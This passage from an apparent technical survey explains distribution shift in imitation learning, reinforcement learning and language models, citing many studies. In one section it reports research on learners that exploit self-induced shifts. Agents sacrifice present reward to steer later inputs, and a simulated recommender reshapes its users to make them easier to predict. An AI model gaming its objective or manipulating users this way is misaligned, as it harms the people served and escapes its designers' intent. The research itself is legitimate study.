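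Zeng and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks by changing only the demonstrator. The policies saw two frames, predicted 15 actions, and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before looking again. With human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate number of actions. With demonstrations from a program that chose its actions from the current situation alone, success was highest when the policies looked again after every action, and it fell almost steadily as they carried out more actions between looks. For a task in which the robot screws a leg into a table top, the researchers then gave the program hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements, and the peak at an intermediate number returned. Policies that looked often tended to hover over the leg, repeating the alignment without grasping it.

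The experiments on compounding covered only the table-leg task. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless demonstrator, the policy did best when it carried out four actions at a time, so compounding mattered when data were scarce. With 200 or more demonstrations, the advantage of four-action chunks disappeared. Another experiment ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, each adding 40 corrections. If compounding were the main reason to use long chunks, these corrections should have helped policies with short chunks the most. But the best chunk length barely changed for the memoryless demonstrator and didn't noticeably change for the one with hidden plans.

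A longer memory had a much larger effect. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, policies given two frames did best when they carried out six actions at a time, while those given 16 or 20 frames did best with one or two. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill from a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small bag, policies with eight frames and two actions at a time succeeded in 90% and 85% of attempts. The best two-frame policies, which carried out eight actions at a time, reached 75% and 80%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the differences could easily be chance.

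The evidence from the simulated demonstrators is stronger, because only the demonstrator changed. It makes memory a better explanation than compounding in these tasks when there are at least a couple of hundred demonstrations, but it doesn't rule out compounding elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking still helped in a simulated tool-hanging task where the expert had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small, or that keeping only the successful runs of an expert that failed about 30% of the time made the demonstrated behavior depend on more than the current state.

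### When the learner cannot represent the expert

In Spencer and colleagues' terms, a policy with two frames of memory can't represent an expert who counts to 16. More recordings don't fix this, so the learner's error rate can't fall below $\epsilon_0$, the lowest rate that any policy in its class can reach on the expert's states.

Foster and colleagues show that the horizon $T$ matters again when no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. If behavior cloning is trained to minimize the number of mistakes, the bound on its lost reward becomes $RT(K/n + \epsilon_0)$, up to constants, and in the worst case the learner does lose that much. More recordings shrink only the first term. Suppose each of 100 steps can earn a reward of 1 and the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert in 0.1% of the expert's states. The second term is then 10 out of a possible 100, even with unlimited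 data. With the logarithmic loss, the factor $T$ disappears from the bound if the class contains a policy whose distribution over *whole runs* is close to the expert's. This condition is much stricter than a low rate of disagreement per step, because a small mismatch at every step can add up to a large one over a run.

Queries to the expert can lower the extra cost from this floor when $u$ is small. Spencer and colleagues propose a method for the Goldilocks regime that needs a simulator instead of queries. It runs the learner in the simulator to estimate how often it visits each state, then weights each expert example by the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's. In the earlier example, images of the road's edge would count ten times as much as before, so a learner with limited capacity would use more of it for steering back. The weights depend on the policy, so the method repeats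 the two steps, much as DAgger alternates between running and training. If the estimated ratios are off by $\gamma$ on average, the extra cost is at most $uT(\epsilon + \gamma)$. The method can't help with a state that the expert never visited, because there is no example to reweight.

Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in the real world. They couldn't show an advantage over behavior cloning on the standard benchmarks, which already matched the expert there.

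Querying the expert can also reduce the data a learner needs when the policy class contains the expert. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the correction at the second step is easy to learn. A learner trained only on recordings has to learn the complicated pattern, while one using DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the correction from a handful of runs. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and the benefit of querying in it does not depend on the horizon.

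### Assumptions and growth rates

In the table, $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the expert's states, except in DAgger's bound $uT\epsilon$, where it is the rate on the learner's own states. The results leave out constant factors, and the first six rows assume that each step has a cost or reward of at most 1.

| Assumptions | Terrain | How the learner's loss grows with $T$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
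| Only the error rate $\epsilon$ is known | Either | At most $T^2\epsilon$ | Ross and Bagnell |
| The class contains a deterministic expert, and all steps share one network; discrete actions | Either | At most $TK/n$, or $K/n$ if a whole run earns at most 1 | Foster and colleagues |
| A separate rule for every state and step, unknown dynamics | Ridge, even for the expert | $S\,T^2/n$ in the worst case, with or without queries | Rajaraman and colleagues |
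| The same, but with known dynamics and a deterministic expert | Either | At most $S\,T^{3/2}/n$ | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| The class lacks the expert, but the expert visits all of the learner's states | Valley for the expert if $u$ is small | At most $CuT\epsilon$ | Spencer and colleagues |
| The class lacks the expert, and the learner reaches states the expert never visits | Ridge for the learner | $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case; at most $uT\epsilon$ with queries | Spencer and colleagues |
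| Continuous actions, a smooth and simple policy, unknown dynamics | Valley for the expert, ridge for the learner | At least $1.05^T$ times the copying error in the worst case, up to a ceiling | *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* |
| Continuous actions, and the system stays stable under the learner's control | Valley for both | At most a constant times the total copying error | *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* |

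## New states in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a person scores the agent's behavior instead of showing it what to do as in imitation learning, giving positive rewards for desirable actions and negative rewards for undesirable ones (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The agent tries actions and adjusts its policy so that those with a high total reward become more likely. Many algorithms also estimate the *value* $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterward. Each reward in this total is usually multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count a little less.

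Since the agent collects its own data, it trains on states from its own distribution $d_\pi$, and the mismatch between expert and learner disappears. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) illustrate the benefit with a small example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*. A road has three lanes, the driver loses reward only in the bottom one, and the expert always stays in the middle. At the second step, the learner swerves down one lane with probability $\epsilon T$, and after that it drives straight. Behavior cloning copies the expert and goes straight at the first step, so the swerve puts the car in the bottom lane for the rest of the run. With a horizon of 100 and $\epsilon$ of 0.001, it loses 9.9 reward on average. A learner that practices whole runs learns to move *up* at the first step, because the later swerve then only takes it back to the middle. It loses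 no reward, even though its first action differs from the expert's.

The agent still has to find the good states before it can train on them, and Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of interactions this takes grows like the number of actions raised to the power of the horizon. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about a million. Starting the practice runs from states that an expert visited removes the exponential growth, but it brings back the quadratic bound, since the learner is again practicing in states it may not reach by itself. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm mixes expert states with the usual starting states. Even after the agent has found a good policy, it visits few states off its usual path, so anything that moves it off that path can put it somewhere it has hardly trained.

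### Three measures of novelty

*State novelty* is how poorly the training data cover a state. The simplest measure is the visit count $N(s)$, the number of times the state has occurred in training. It is well grounded in theory, because uncertainty about an action's effect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. But it is useless for camera images or game screens, which almost never repeat exactly. Nearly every state has a count of zero, even one that differs from a familiar state by a single pixel.

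Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore derived a *pseudo-count* from a density model, a program that learns how probable each state is. Let $\rho$ be the probability the model gives to a state, and $\rho'$ the probability it gives to the same state after training on it once more. If the model behaved like a table of counts, with $\hat N$ visits to this state among $\hat n$ visits in all, then

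$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Solving the two equations for $\hat N$ gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose the model gives a new image a probability of 0.02, because it resembles earlier ones, and 0.0297 after training on it. The pseudo-count is 2, although the exact image has never occurred before. If the probability had risen from 0.001 to 0.0109, the pseudo-count would be 0.1. By this measure, a state is new if training on it once raises the model's estimate by a large proportion.

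Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time. It then grew roughly in proportion to the real count, even though the cars were in different places at each crossing, but it was only a fraction of the real count. The pseudo-count also depends on the density model, whose probability for a state must never fall after it trains on that state. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the model's learning rate must also decay over time.

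*Random network distillation* measures the novelty of a state without using probabilities. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) take a neural network with random weights and never train it. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the first network's outputs on the states the agent visits. The predictor's error measures novelty because it is low for states like those the predictor has often trained on and usually high for others.

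Even before training, this error differs from state to state because of the two networks' random initial weights, so two equally unfamiliar states can get different novelty scores. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reduces this inconsistency by using several random networks as targets instead of one. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the targets from a normal distribution, and acknowledges that its analysis treats the targets for different states as independent when similar states probably have similar targets.

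### Exploration bonuses

Designers use these measures mainly to make agents explore. The agent receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus that is larger in newer states. Bellemare and colleagues used

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}$$

which is 0.5 for a state with a pseudo-count of zero, about 0.05 after one visit, and 0.005 after 100. The agent seeks out unfamiliar states, the bonus there fades as it visits them, and it moves on. An exploration bonus is therefore a deliberate shift in the agent's own state distribution.

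A bonus for reaching new states helps most where rewards are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero, an agent with the bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms of the first level within 50 million frames. Burda and colleagues report that random network distillation was the first method to beat the average human score on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. *HAC Explore* (2021) says that nobody had yet shown the method to help agents explore over long distances with continuous actions.

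### A screen of random noise

The three measures can disagree completely. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) describes the best-known hard case, the "noisy TV" thought experiment, in which an agent comes across a screen that shows an endless series of unique images. For example, the screen might have 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white at random.

There are about $10^{30}$ such images, so the visit count of the next one is always zero. If the agent's bonus used exact counts, it would get the maximum bonus of 0.5 at every step it watched.

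A density model that only records how often each pixel has been white gives either color a probability of about one half after $n$ noise images. One more image raises the probability of the color it shows at each pixel by a factor of about $1 + 1/n$. The probability of the whole 100-pixel image therefore rises by a factor of about $e^{100/n}$, which makes the pseudo-count about $1/(e^{100/n}-1)$. That is 0.6 after 100 images, 9.5 after 1,000 and 99.5 after 10,000. By then the bonus has dropped to 0.005, about what the agent would get for a state it had visited 100 times, even though no image has repeated.

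With random network distillation, how long noise keeps earning a bonus depends on the networks. If both were linear, about 100 varied images would be enough to determine every weight of the predictor, and its error on all later noise would be zero. A deep predictor may need far more images before it can reproduce the random network's output on noise it hasn't seen, and the bonus persists until then.

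Whether a state is new depends on which states the measure of novelty treats as alike. A difference between states matters for an agent's behavior if it affects what the agent ought to do, and noise on a screen usually doesn't. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* applies this idea by rewarding the agent for errors in its value estimates, so random images attract it only if they also affect its total reward.

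### Off the usual path

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents behave outside the states they normally visit. They used *Amidar*, a game like Pac-Man in which the player moves around a grid, scores the first time they travel along each segment, and dies if they touch one of five enemies. The researchers rebuilt the game so that they could change single details, and trained deep Q-networks, which estimate $Q(s,a)$ from the screen and pick the action with the highest value.

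The agent could have reached some of the test states but normally didn't. The researchers produced these by letting a human or another agent play first, or by forcing 10 or 20 random actions mid-game. Other test states, such as a board with a few segments already filled in or a player in a different starting position, were impossible to reach from the game's fixed start.

With a single extra segment filled in, the agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward, although the change put it closer to finishing the level. After changes of this kind, it often stood still until an enemy reached it. The states weren't especially hard, since agents trained from the start with random positions reached 90% of the normal score, and those trained with filled segments reached 77%. The agent also consistently overestimated the value of unfamiliar states, while its errors on its normal path were small and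 evenly split between overestimates and underestimates.

Witty and colleagues then measured how far each test state was from the training states, using the activations of the network's last layer. The agent did worst in the states furthest from the training states. This fourth measure of novelty depends on which states the agent's network represents similarly.

The most dramatic failures occurred in states that the agent could not bring about itself, since it can't fill in a segment before the game begins. The agent performed better in states that other players or random moves produced, though still below normal.

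Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, found severe failures even though they used only reachable states. They trained 160 agents to control simulated walking and hopping robots, ten for each combination of four robots and four training methods. In each test, one agent started a run and another took over in the middle. They used only successful runs, so at least one agent could carry on from every handover state. The table gives the percentage of handovers after which the robot fell for two of the methods, PPO and SAC. PPO trains only on recent runs of the current policy, while SAC also reuses old experience and rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

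| Robot | PPO agent, own states | PPO agent, another PPO agent's states | SAC agent, own states | SAC agent, another SAC agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9 | 81.6 | 0.9 | 38.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.0 | 70.1 | 0.8 | 26.9 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 56.5 | 0.4 | 32.6 |
| Ant | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The agents in each comparison had the same training method, robot and task, and differed only in their random seeds. Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six humanoid agents and found almost no overlap between them. Each agent had settled on its own way of holding the upper body still, so an agent taking over from another first had to correct an unfamiliar posture without falling. The four-legged Ant rarely fell, whichever agent had been controlling it, so the effect of an unfamiliar state depends on how stable the robot's body is.

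The agents' value estimates partly predicted failure. On the humanoid, SAC agents estimated an average value of 590 in their own states, 305 in other SAC agents' states where they went on to succeed, and 103 in those where they went on to fail. But the estimates for the last two groups overlapped considerably, so a threshold on the estimate would miss some failures and raise false alarms.

These failures differ from compounding errors. The PPO agents almost never fell when they ran alone from start to finish, because their own small deviations stayed within states they had trained on, so something else had to move them out of those states. In deployment, a push, a worn joint or a person who hands over the controls can do that, and the agent's next actions, taken in a state it hasn't trained on, can then carry it further away.

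### Habits that work only on the path

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) explains how an agent can lose an ability it had earlier in training. In its example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. At first it needs to remember the signal. Once it has learned to take the upper corridor after green and the lower one after purple, its location gives the same information, and its network can ignore the signal. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from one corridor to the other, and the agents often went on to the wrong goal.

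They call this *policy confounding*. The agent's own policy creates a correlation between location and signal that the maze itself doesn't contain. If $\Phi(s)$ is the part of the state that the network uses, here only the location, a policy confounds it when the reward differs between two cases:

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

The left side is the reward when the policy itself brought the agent to that location. The right side is the reward when something else placed the agent there, regardless of which signal it had seen. The green goal always gives $+1$ on the left, but can give $+1$ or $-1$ on the right. ALVINN's reliance on the ditch was a similar mistake, except that the road created that correlation, while here the agent creates it through its own actions.

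In experiments by Suau and colleagues, PPO performed well off the path early in training and got worse once it had committed to one route. A deep Q-network kept performing well there because it also trains on stored experience from its earlier, more varied policies. When the researchers cut that store from 100,000 steps to the latest 10,000, the Q-network failed in the same way. Taking random actions at 20% of steps protected PPO in this maze but not in another, where the agent had to fetch a key. These environments are all tiny grid worlds, and the researchers leave open how often the effect occurs in realistic tasks.

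Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that the problem is reduced when algorithms weight each action by its *advantage* instead of its value $Q$, as many already do. The advantage is $Q$ minus the average value of the states that the network treats as the same. Suppose that in the last cell before the locked door, the agent has the key 99% of the time, and walking right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the network looks only at the location, the average value is 0.99, so the advantage of walking right is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ with the key and $0 - 0.99 = -0.99$ without it. Weighted by how often they occur, both cases contribute 0.0099, in opposite directions. The rare case therefore counts as much as the common one, and the network improves only by taking the key into account. With plain $Q$-values, the common case contributes 0.99 and the rare one nothing. Using the advantage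 can't help with states that never occur in the training batch, so the batch must still include a few examples without the key.

Varied experience also helped most in the Amidar study. Agents that began each training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward as the standard agent in games that humans had started and in all the altered games. Training longer, until the reward stopped rising, slightly reduced performance off the agent's own path. Lan and colleagues got a similar benefit by sometimes restarting the agent from states in its own earlier runs. This cut SAC's failure rate after a handover to less than a third in most settings, without reducing performance in ordinary runs.

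Training on more states helps less if the agent learns inaccurate values for them. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) added random moves to the training data of an agent navigating four connected rooms. The agent did slightly better on new room layouts, but its value estimates became less accurate on average across the training layouts. Their remedy, Explore-Go, starts every training episode with pure exploration and only then lets the agent pursue its goal and learn, so that it experiences what follows from the unusual states. An agent trained this way generalized better than both the original agent and the one trained with random moves.

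### Uncertainty about the environment

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that limited training is a problem even if the agent learns everything its training environments can teach. They imagine a robot that feeds otters and has to find the otter enclosure in each new zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so the map is the better strategy there. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, it should have looked through the windows.

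The map shows where the otters are, but the robot hasn't seen enough maps to know how to read a new one, so the location is effectively hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the whole state. Here, the hidden part is which of the many environments consistent with the training data the agent is in.

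They tested the idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An ordinary Q-network learned to name every training picture on the first try. It sometimes guessed wrong on a new picture, and then repeated that guess at every later step, because nothing in training had required it to change its guess.

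Suppose the training data support a 70% chance that a picture shows a coat, 20% a shirt and 10% a dress, and the agent has 20 guesses and loses a point for each wrong one. An agent that always says "coat" loses 20 points in 30% of cases, or 6 on average. One that tries the labels from most to least likely loses $0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.4$ on average. If the agent can't remember its guesses, its best policy is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which loses about 1.6. A policy can therefore be optimal in every environment the agent has trained in and still be a poor choice for the next one. An agent that never failed in training also has no practice in what to do after a failure.

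Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on different samples of the training levels and penalizes them for disagreeing. On four video games with 200 training levels each, it beat PPO on new levels in three and matched it in the fourth. When the two were trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's performance on new levels fell until it was worse than the random policy it had started from. LEEP's performance on new levels didn't fall during training.

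### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards and cannot act until training is over. This is attractive for robots or medical treatment, where trial and error is dangerous. But it also systematically pushes the agent toward states the data don't cover.

Q-learning trains its estimate for a recorded step, in which action $a$ in state $s$ earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, toward the target

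$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s', a')$$

The maximum runs over all possible actions, including those that nobody ever took in $s'$. Write each estimate as the true value plus an error, $\hat Q = Q + e$, and suppose the errors average zero. The maximum tends to pick actions with positive errors, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big] \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s',a')\big] = \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

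For example, suppose ten actions each have a true value of 10. The agent's estimate is accurate for the recorded action, but its estimates for the other nine have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent will prefer an action with no data with probability $1 - 0.5^9$, or 99.8%, and on average it will overestimate the value of its preferred action by about 1.5.

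The next update passes this excess to the preceding state. If this happens in every state, and the guesses for unrecorded actions rise along with those for recorded actions, the overestimate $B$ of the recorded actions settles where $B = \gamma(B + 1.5)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $B$ is about 150, while the actions' true value is 10.

An agent that can act during training would correct an overestimated value by trying the action, getting a disappointing reward, and lowering the estimate. An agent trained offline keeps the error until deployment, when it takes the unrecorded action and arrives in a state that its data may not contain. Behavior cloning also leads to unrecorded actions, but it picks them because it fails to copy the expert, not because it estimates their value to be highest, as offline Q-learning does.

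In one experiment in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) trained two agents to control a simulated robot, using the same algorithm and the same stored data at the same time. Only one agent acted and added to the data, and the other performed far worse. Because both learned from the same data, the difference came from whose actions had produced it and from the passive agent's inability to test its own estimates.

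Their remedy was to let the agent choose only among actions similar to those recorded in similar states. Later methods also kept the agent near the data, but in different ways. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates of actions that the data don't support. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during training. Another approach, called anti-exploration, subtracts the novelty-based exploration bonus instead of adding it, as in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*.

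In the example with ten actions, subtracting 2 from each unrecorded action's estimate cuts the share of states in which the agent prefers an unrecorded action from 99.8% to about 19%. But the agent then usually rejects even an unrecorded action that really is better by 1. Choosing how pessimistic to be requires a judgment about how much the recorded behavior can be improved, because the recordings don't determine this.

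Two papers from 2025 focus less on forbidding unfamiliar actions and more on acting under uncertainty. *Reflect-then-Plan* treats offline learning as an epistemic POMDP, because gaps in the dataset leave the agent unsure how the environment behaves there, and it plans at test time using learned models of the environment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses the same formalism but drops the penalty on uncertain outcomes. It trains a policy to get the best average result over the environments that fit the data and to adapt as it learns which one it is in. Such a policy may deliberately visit unfamiliar states at test time to find out, which is more acceptable in a game than in a hospital ward, where a bad step can do more harm.

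### When a new state pays

So far the agent has reached unfamiliar states because something pushed it there, because it made a mistake, or because its estimates were wrong. It may also go there because the reward is higher. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, which includes performative prediction. They studied whether a learner will exploit such a shift when its designer meant it to take its inputs as given.

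One test is a game in which each choice affects the next round. In a simplified version, the agent can give up 1 point now to gain 2 points in the next round. The designer trains it on immediate reward only, so it should never make this trade. Over 100 rounds, an agent that never makes the trade scores 0, and one that always makes it scores $-100 + 2 \times 99 = 98$.

A common way to tune training settings is to add an outer loop that trains several agents side by side and occasionally replaces the worst with copies of the best. If the loop compares scores over many rounds, it favors agents that give up reward in the current round to shift later rounds in their favor, even though each agent's own training objective counts only the current round. Krueger and colleagues found that adding such a loop can bring out this behavior. The incentive already existed, because the shift always raised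 later reward, but the inner training could not respond to it.

They found a similar effect in a simulated recommender system, whose choice of articles changed which users came back and what interested them. With the outer loop, the recommender predicted its users' clicks better but also changed the user population more. Accuracy rises when users become easier to predict, just as it does when the recommender gets better at predicting them. Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between environments during training, so the learner that changes an environment is usually not the one that benefits. These small simulations show that the mechanism exists but don't measure how strong it is in a commercial recommender.

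It is important to distinguish agents that enter new states by mistake from agents that enter them because doing so increases their reward. A van that drifts to the edge of the road is making a mistake by its own standard. More training data, a better network or an expert's corrections make the drift rarer, and the agent performs badly once it gets there. An agent that gives up 1 unit of reward to gain 2 is acting correctly by the standard used to select it. Better training makes this behavior more frequent, and the agent may act very capably in the states it brings about. An agent that sits in front of a noisy screen to collect its exploration bonus also belongs in this second group, even though its behavior looks foolish.

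Offline Q-learning lies between the two, since the agent heads for the unfamiliar state expecting a reward that isn't there. The cases can be distinguished in practice by removing the reward and training again. The drifting van will still drift, because no reward drew it to the edge, while the agent that was giving up reward now to get more in the next round will stop doing so.

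## Language models that act on their own earlier output

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It reads the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next token, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. In the terms used for the van, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. An answer of 1,000 tokens is a rollout with a horizon of 1,000.

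A language-model agent also uses tools. In each *turn* it writes some reasoning and a command, for example to open a file or run a test, and the environment adds the command's output to the transcript. All of this becomes part of the state. An analysis can treat either a single token or a whole turn as the action, whichever is more convenient.

Ordinary language-model training is behavior cloning. The model learns to predict each token of human-written text from the tokens before it. Writers usually fix their mistakes before publishing, so published text contains few mistakes followed by a correction, just as Pomerleau's recordings of good driving never showed the van returning from the edge of the road.

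A van that steers back to the middle of the road returns to its earlier state, but a language model's transcript only gets longer. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's states as a tree, where each new token is a branch and only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. The model therefore can't return to a state without the mistake. It can only recover by continuing well after it, for example by pointing out the error and redoing the step.

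### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

*Teacher forcing* means training a model to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens. In use, the model reads its own earlier tokens instead, and the resulting loss of quality is called *exposure bias*. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that early mistakes can grow quickly because they may take the model to a part of the state space it never saw in training.

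Their remedy, *scheduled sampling*, flips a coin for every token during training. With probability $p_i$ the model receives the correct previous token, and otherwise it receives a token that it has produced itself. The probability falls as training goes on, for example according to

$$p_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}$$

where $i$ counts training steps and $k$ sets the pace. With $k = 1{,}000$, the model sees the correct token 99.9% of the time at first, half the time after about 6,900 steps, and 4% of the time after 10,000.

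Bengio and colleagues tested this on image captioning. The table gives two scores for how closely a caption matches human-written ones.

| Previous token in training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Always the model's own | 11.2 | 49.7 |
| Correct or the model's own, on a schedule | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Correct or a random word, on a schedule | 29.2 | 90.9 |

Feeding the model only its own tokens during training failed because an untrained model produces nonsense and then has to learn from it. Replacing some tokens with random words gave over half of the improvement in CIDEr but less than a quarter of the improvement in BLEU-4. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on any corrupted text, not specifically from the model's own mistakes.

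Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger, but it has no expert to give the correct action in the states the model reaches. Its training targets come from the reference text instead. If the correct caption is "a dog runs" and the model has written "two" instead of "a", the target for the next word is still "dog", although "dogs" would now be right.

### How much ordinary text suffers

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured exposure bias in a 16-layer network trained on Wikipedia articles. The network received the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more tokens from either the article or the network's own output. If exposure bias is serious, the 20 tokens it generates next should be much better after the real text.

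Continuations of real text scored at most about 1% better than continuations of the network's own text on automatic measures of quality and diversity. The gap didn't grow with the length of the earlier text, even at 80 or 100 tokens. Crowd workers also rated the quality of continuations from 0 to 5. The average was 3.61 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the network's own text. The workers' ratings of how well the continuation fit the earlier text were about 3% lower after the network's own text, and this gap didn't clearly grow with length either.

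He and colleagues also shuffled the words of the earlier text, which reduced the BLEU score of the continuation by roughly 6% to 10%. Most of the loss disappeared when they let the network write a longer stretch after the shuffled words before scoring its output. They call this *self-recovery* and suggest that it prevents errors from building up.

He and colleagues tested small models on short texts, and the scores mostly reflect style. If a model writes that a battle took place in 1942 when it took place in 1941, the sentences that follow can be just as fluent and consistent with the wrong year. The test would find little harm, although any later conclusion that depends on the date may be false. The result is good evidence that language models don't drift into gibberish, but it doesn't show whether they stay correct over a long calculation or task.

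### The argument that long answers almost surely fail

The machine learning researcher Yann LeCun argues that models which write one token at a time can't be reliable over long answers. In a thread reproduced on the page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he imagines a tree of possible answers in which only some branches are correct. If each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of leaving the correct branches, an answer of $T$ tokens is correct with probability

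$$(1-\epsilon)^T$$

With an error rate $\epsilon$ of 1% per token, the chance of an output with no errors is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Training can lower $\epsilon$ but can't make it zero, so LeCun concludes that models have to stop generating text one token at a time. He proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture instead, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

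This formula applies to tasks that a single error ruins. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems, especially those that use a program to check their work, satisfy the formula's assumptions that errors are independent and unrecoverable.

Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. But the argument can do without it. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that token $t$ leaves the correct branches, given that all the tokens before it stayed on them. The chance of a correct answer is then exactly

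$$(1-\epsilon_1)(1-\epsilon_2)\cdots(1-\epsilon_T)$$

whether or not the errors are independent. What matters is how fast $\epsilon_t$ falls. Suppose it is 1% for the first 100 tokens and halves with every further 100. The chance of a correct answer then never drops below about 13%, however long the answer gets. With a fixed minimum error rate, it always goes to zero.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the rate does fall, because most tokens are easy. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If $k$ of the $T$ tokens are such *key tokens*, their model is

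$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-\epsilon_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{non}})^{T-k}$$

and $\epsilon_{\text{non}}$, the error rate on the other tokens, approaches zero as the context grows.

This helps a great deal only if the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, since even a book depends on a limited number of important decisions. But if key tokens were a constant 9% of the text, $k$ would grow in proportion to length, and the decay would still be exponential, only slower. They acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

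The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The first three rows give the chance that an answer contains no error. The last row gives the chance that the text ends on a correct path, assuming that a model that has gone wrong returns to a correct path with probability 5% at each token.

| Assumption, with an error rate of 1% | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token can ruin the answer | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 |
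| Only 9% of tokens can | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Only $\sqrt{T}$ tokens can | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| Every token can, but repair is possible | 83% | 83% | 83% |

With a repair rate $r$, the chance of being on a wrong path settles at $\epsilon/(\epsilon + r)$, here one sixth, and doesn't depend on length. (Kääriäinen's copied sequence is the case where $r$ equals $\epsilon$, so half of its outputs end up wrong.)

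### Whether models repair their mistakes

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally states the no-repair assumption as a rule that adding tokens to the model's text and to the correct text never brings the two closer. This is reasonable for an answer the model has already submitted, but wrong for a draft program, because the agent can run the tests, find the bug and edit the file before submitting it.

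A model that leaves its training distribution doesn't necessarily fail. As one participant points out in the discussion under the blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a text can be unlike anything in the training data and still be coherent and true. How often a model continues well after a mistake is still an open empirical question.

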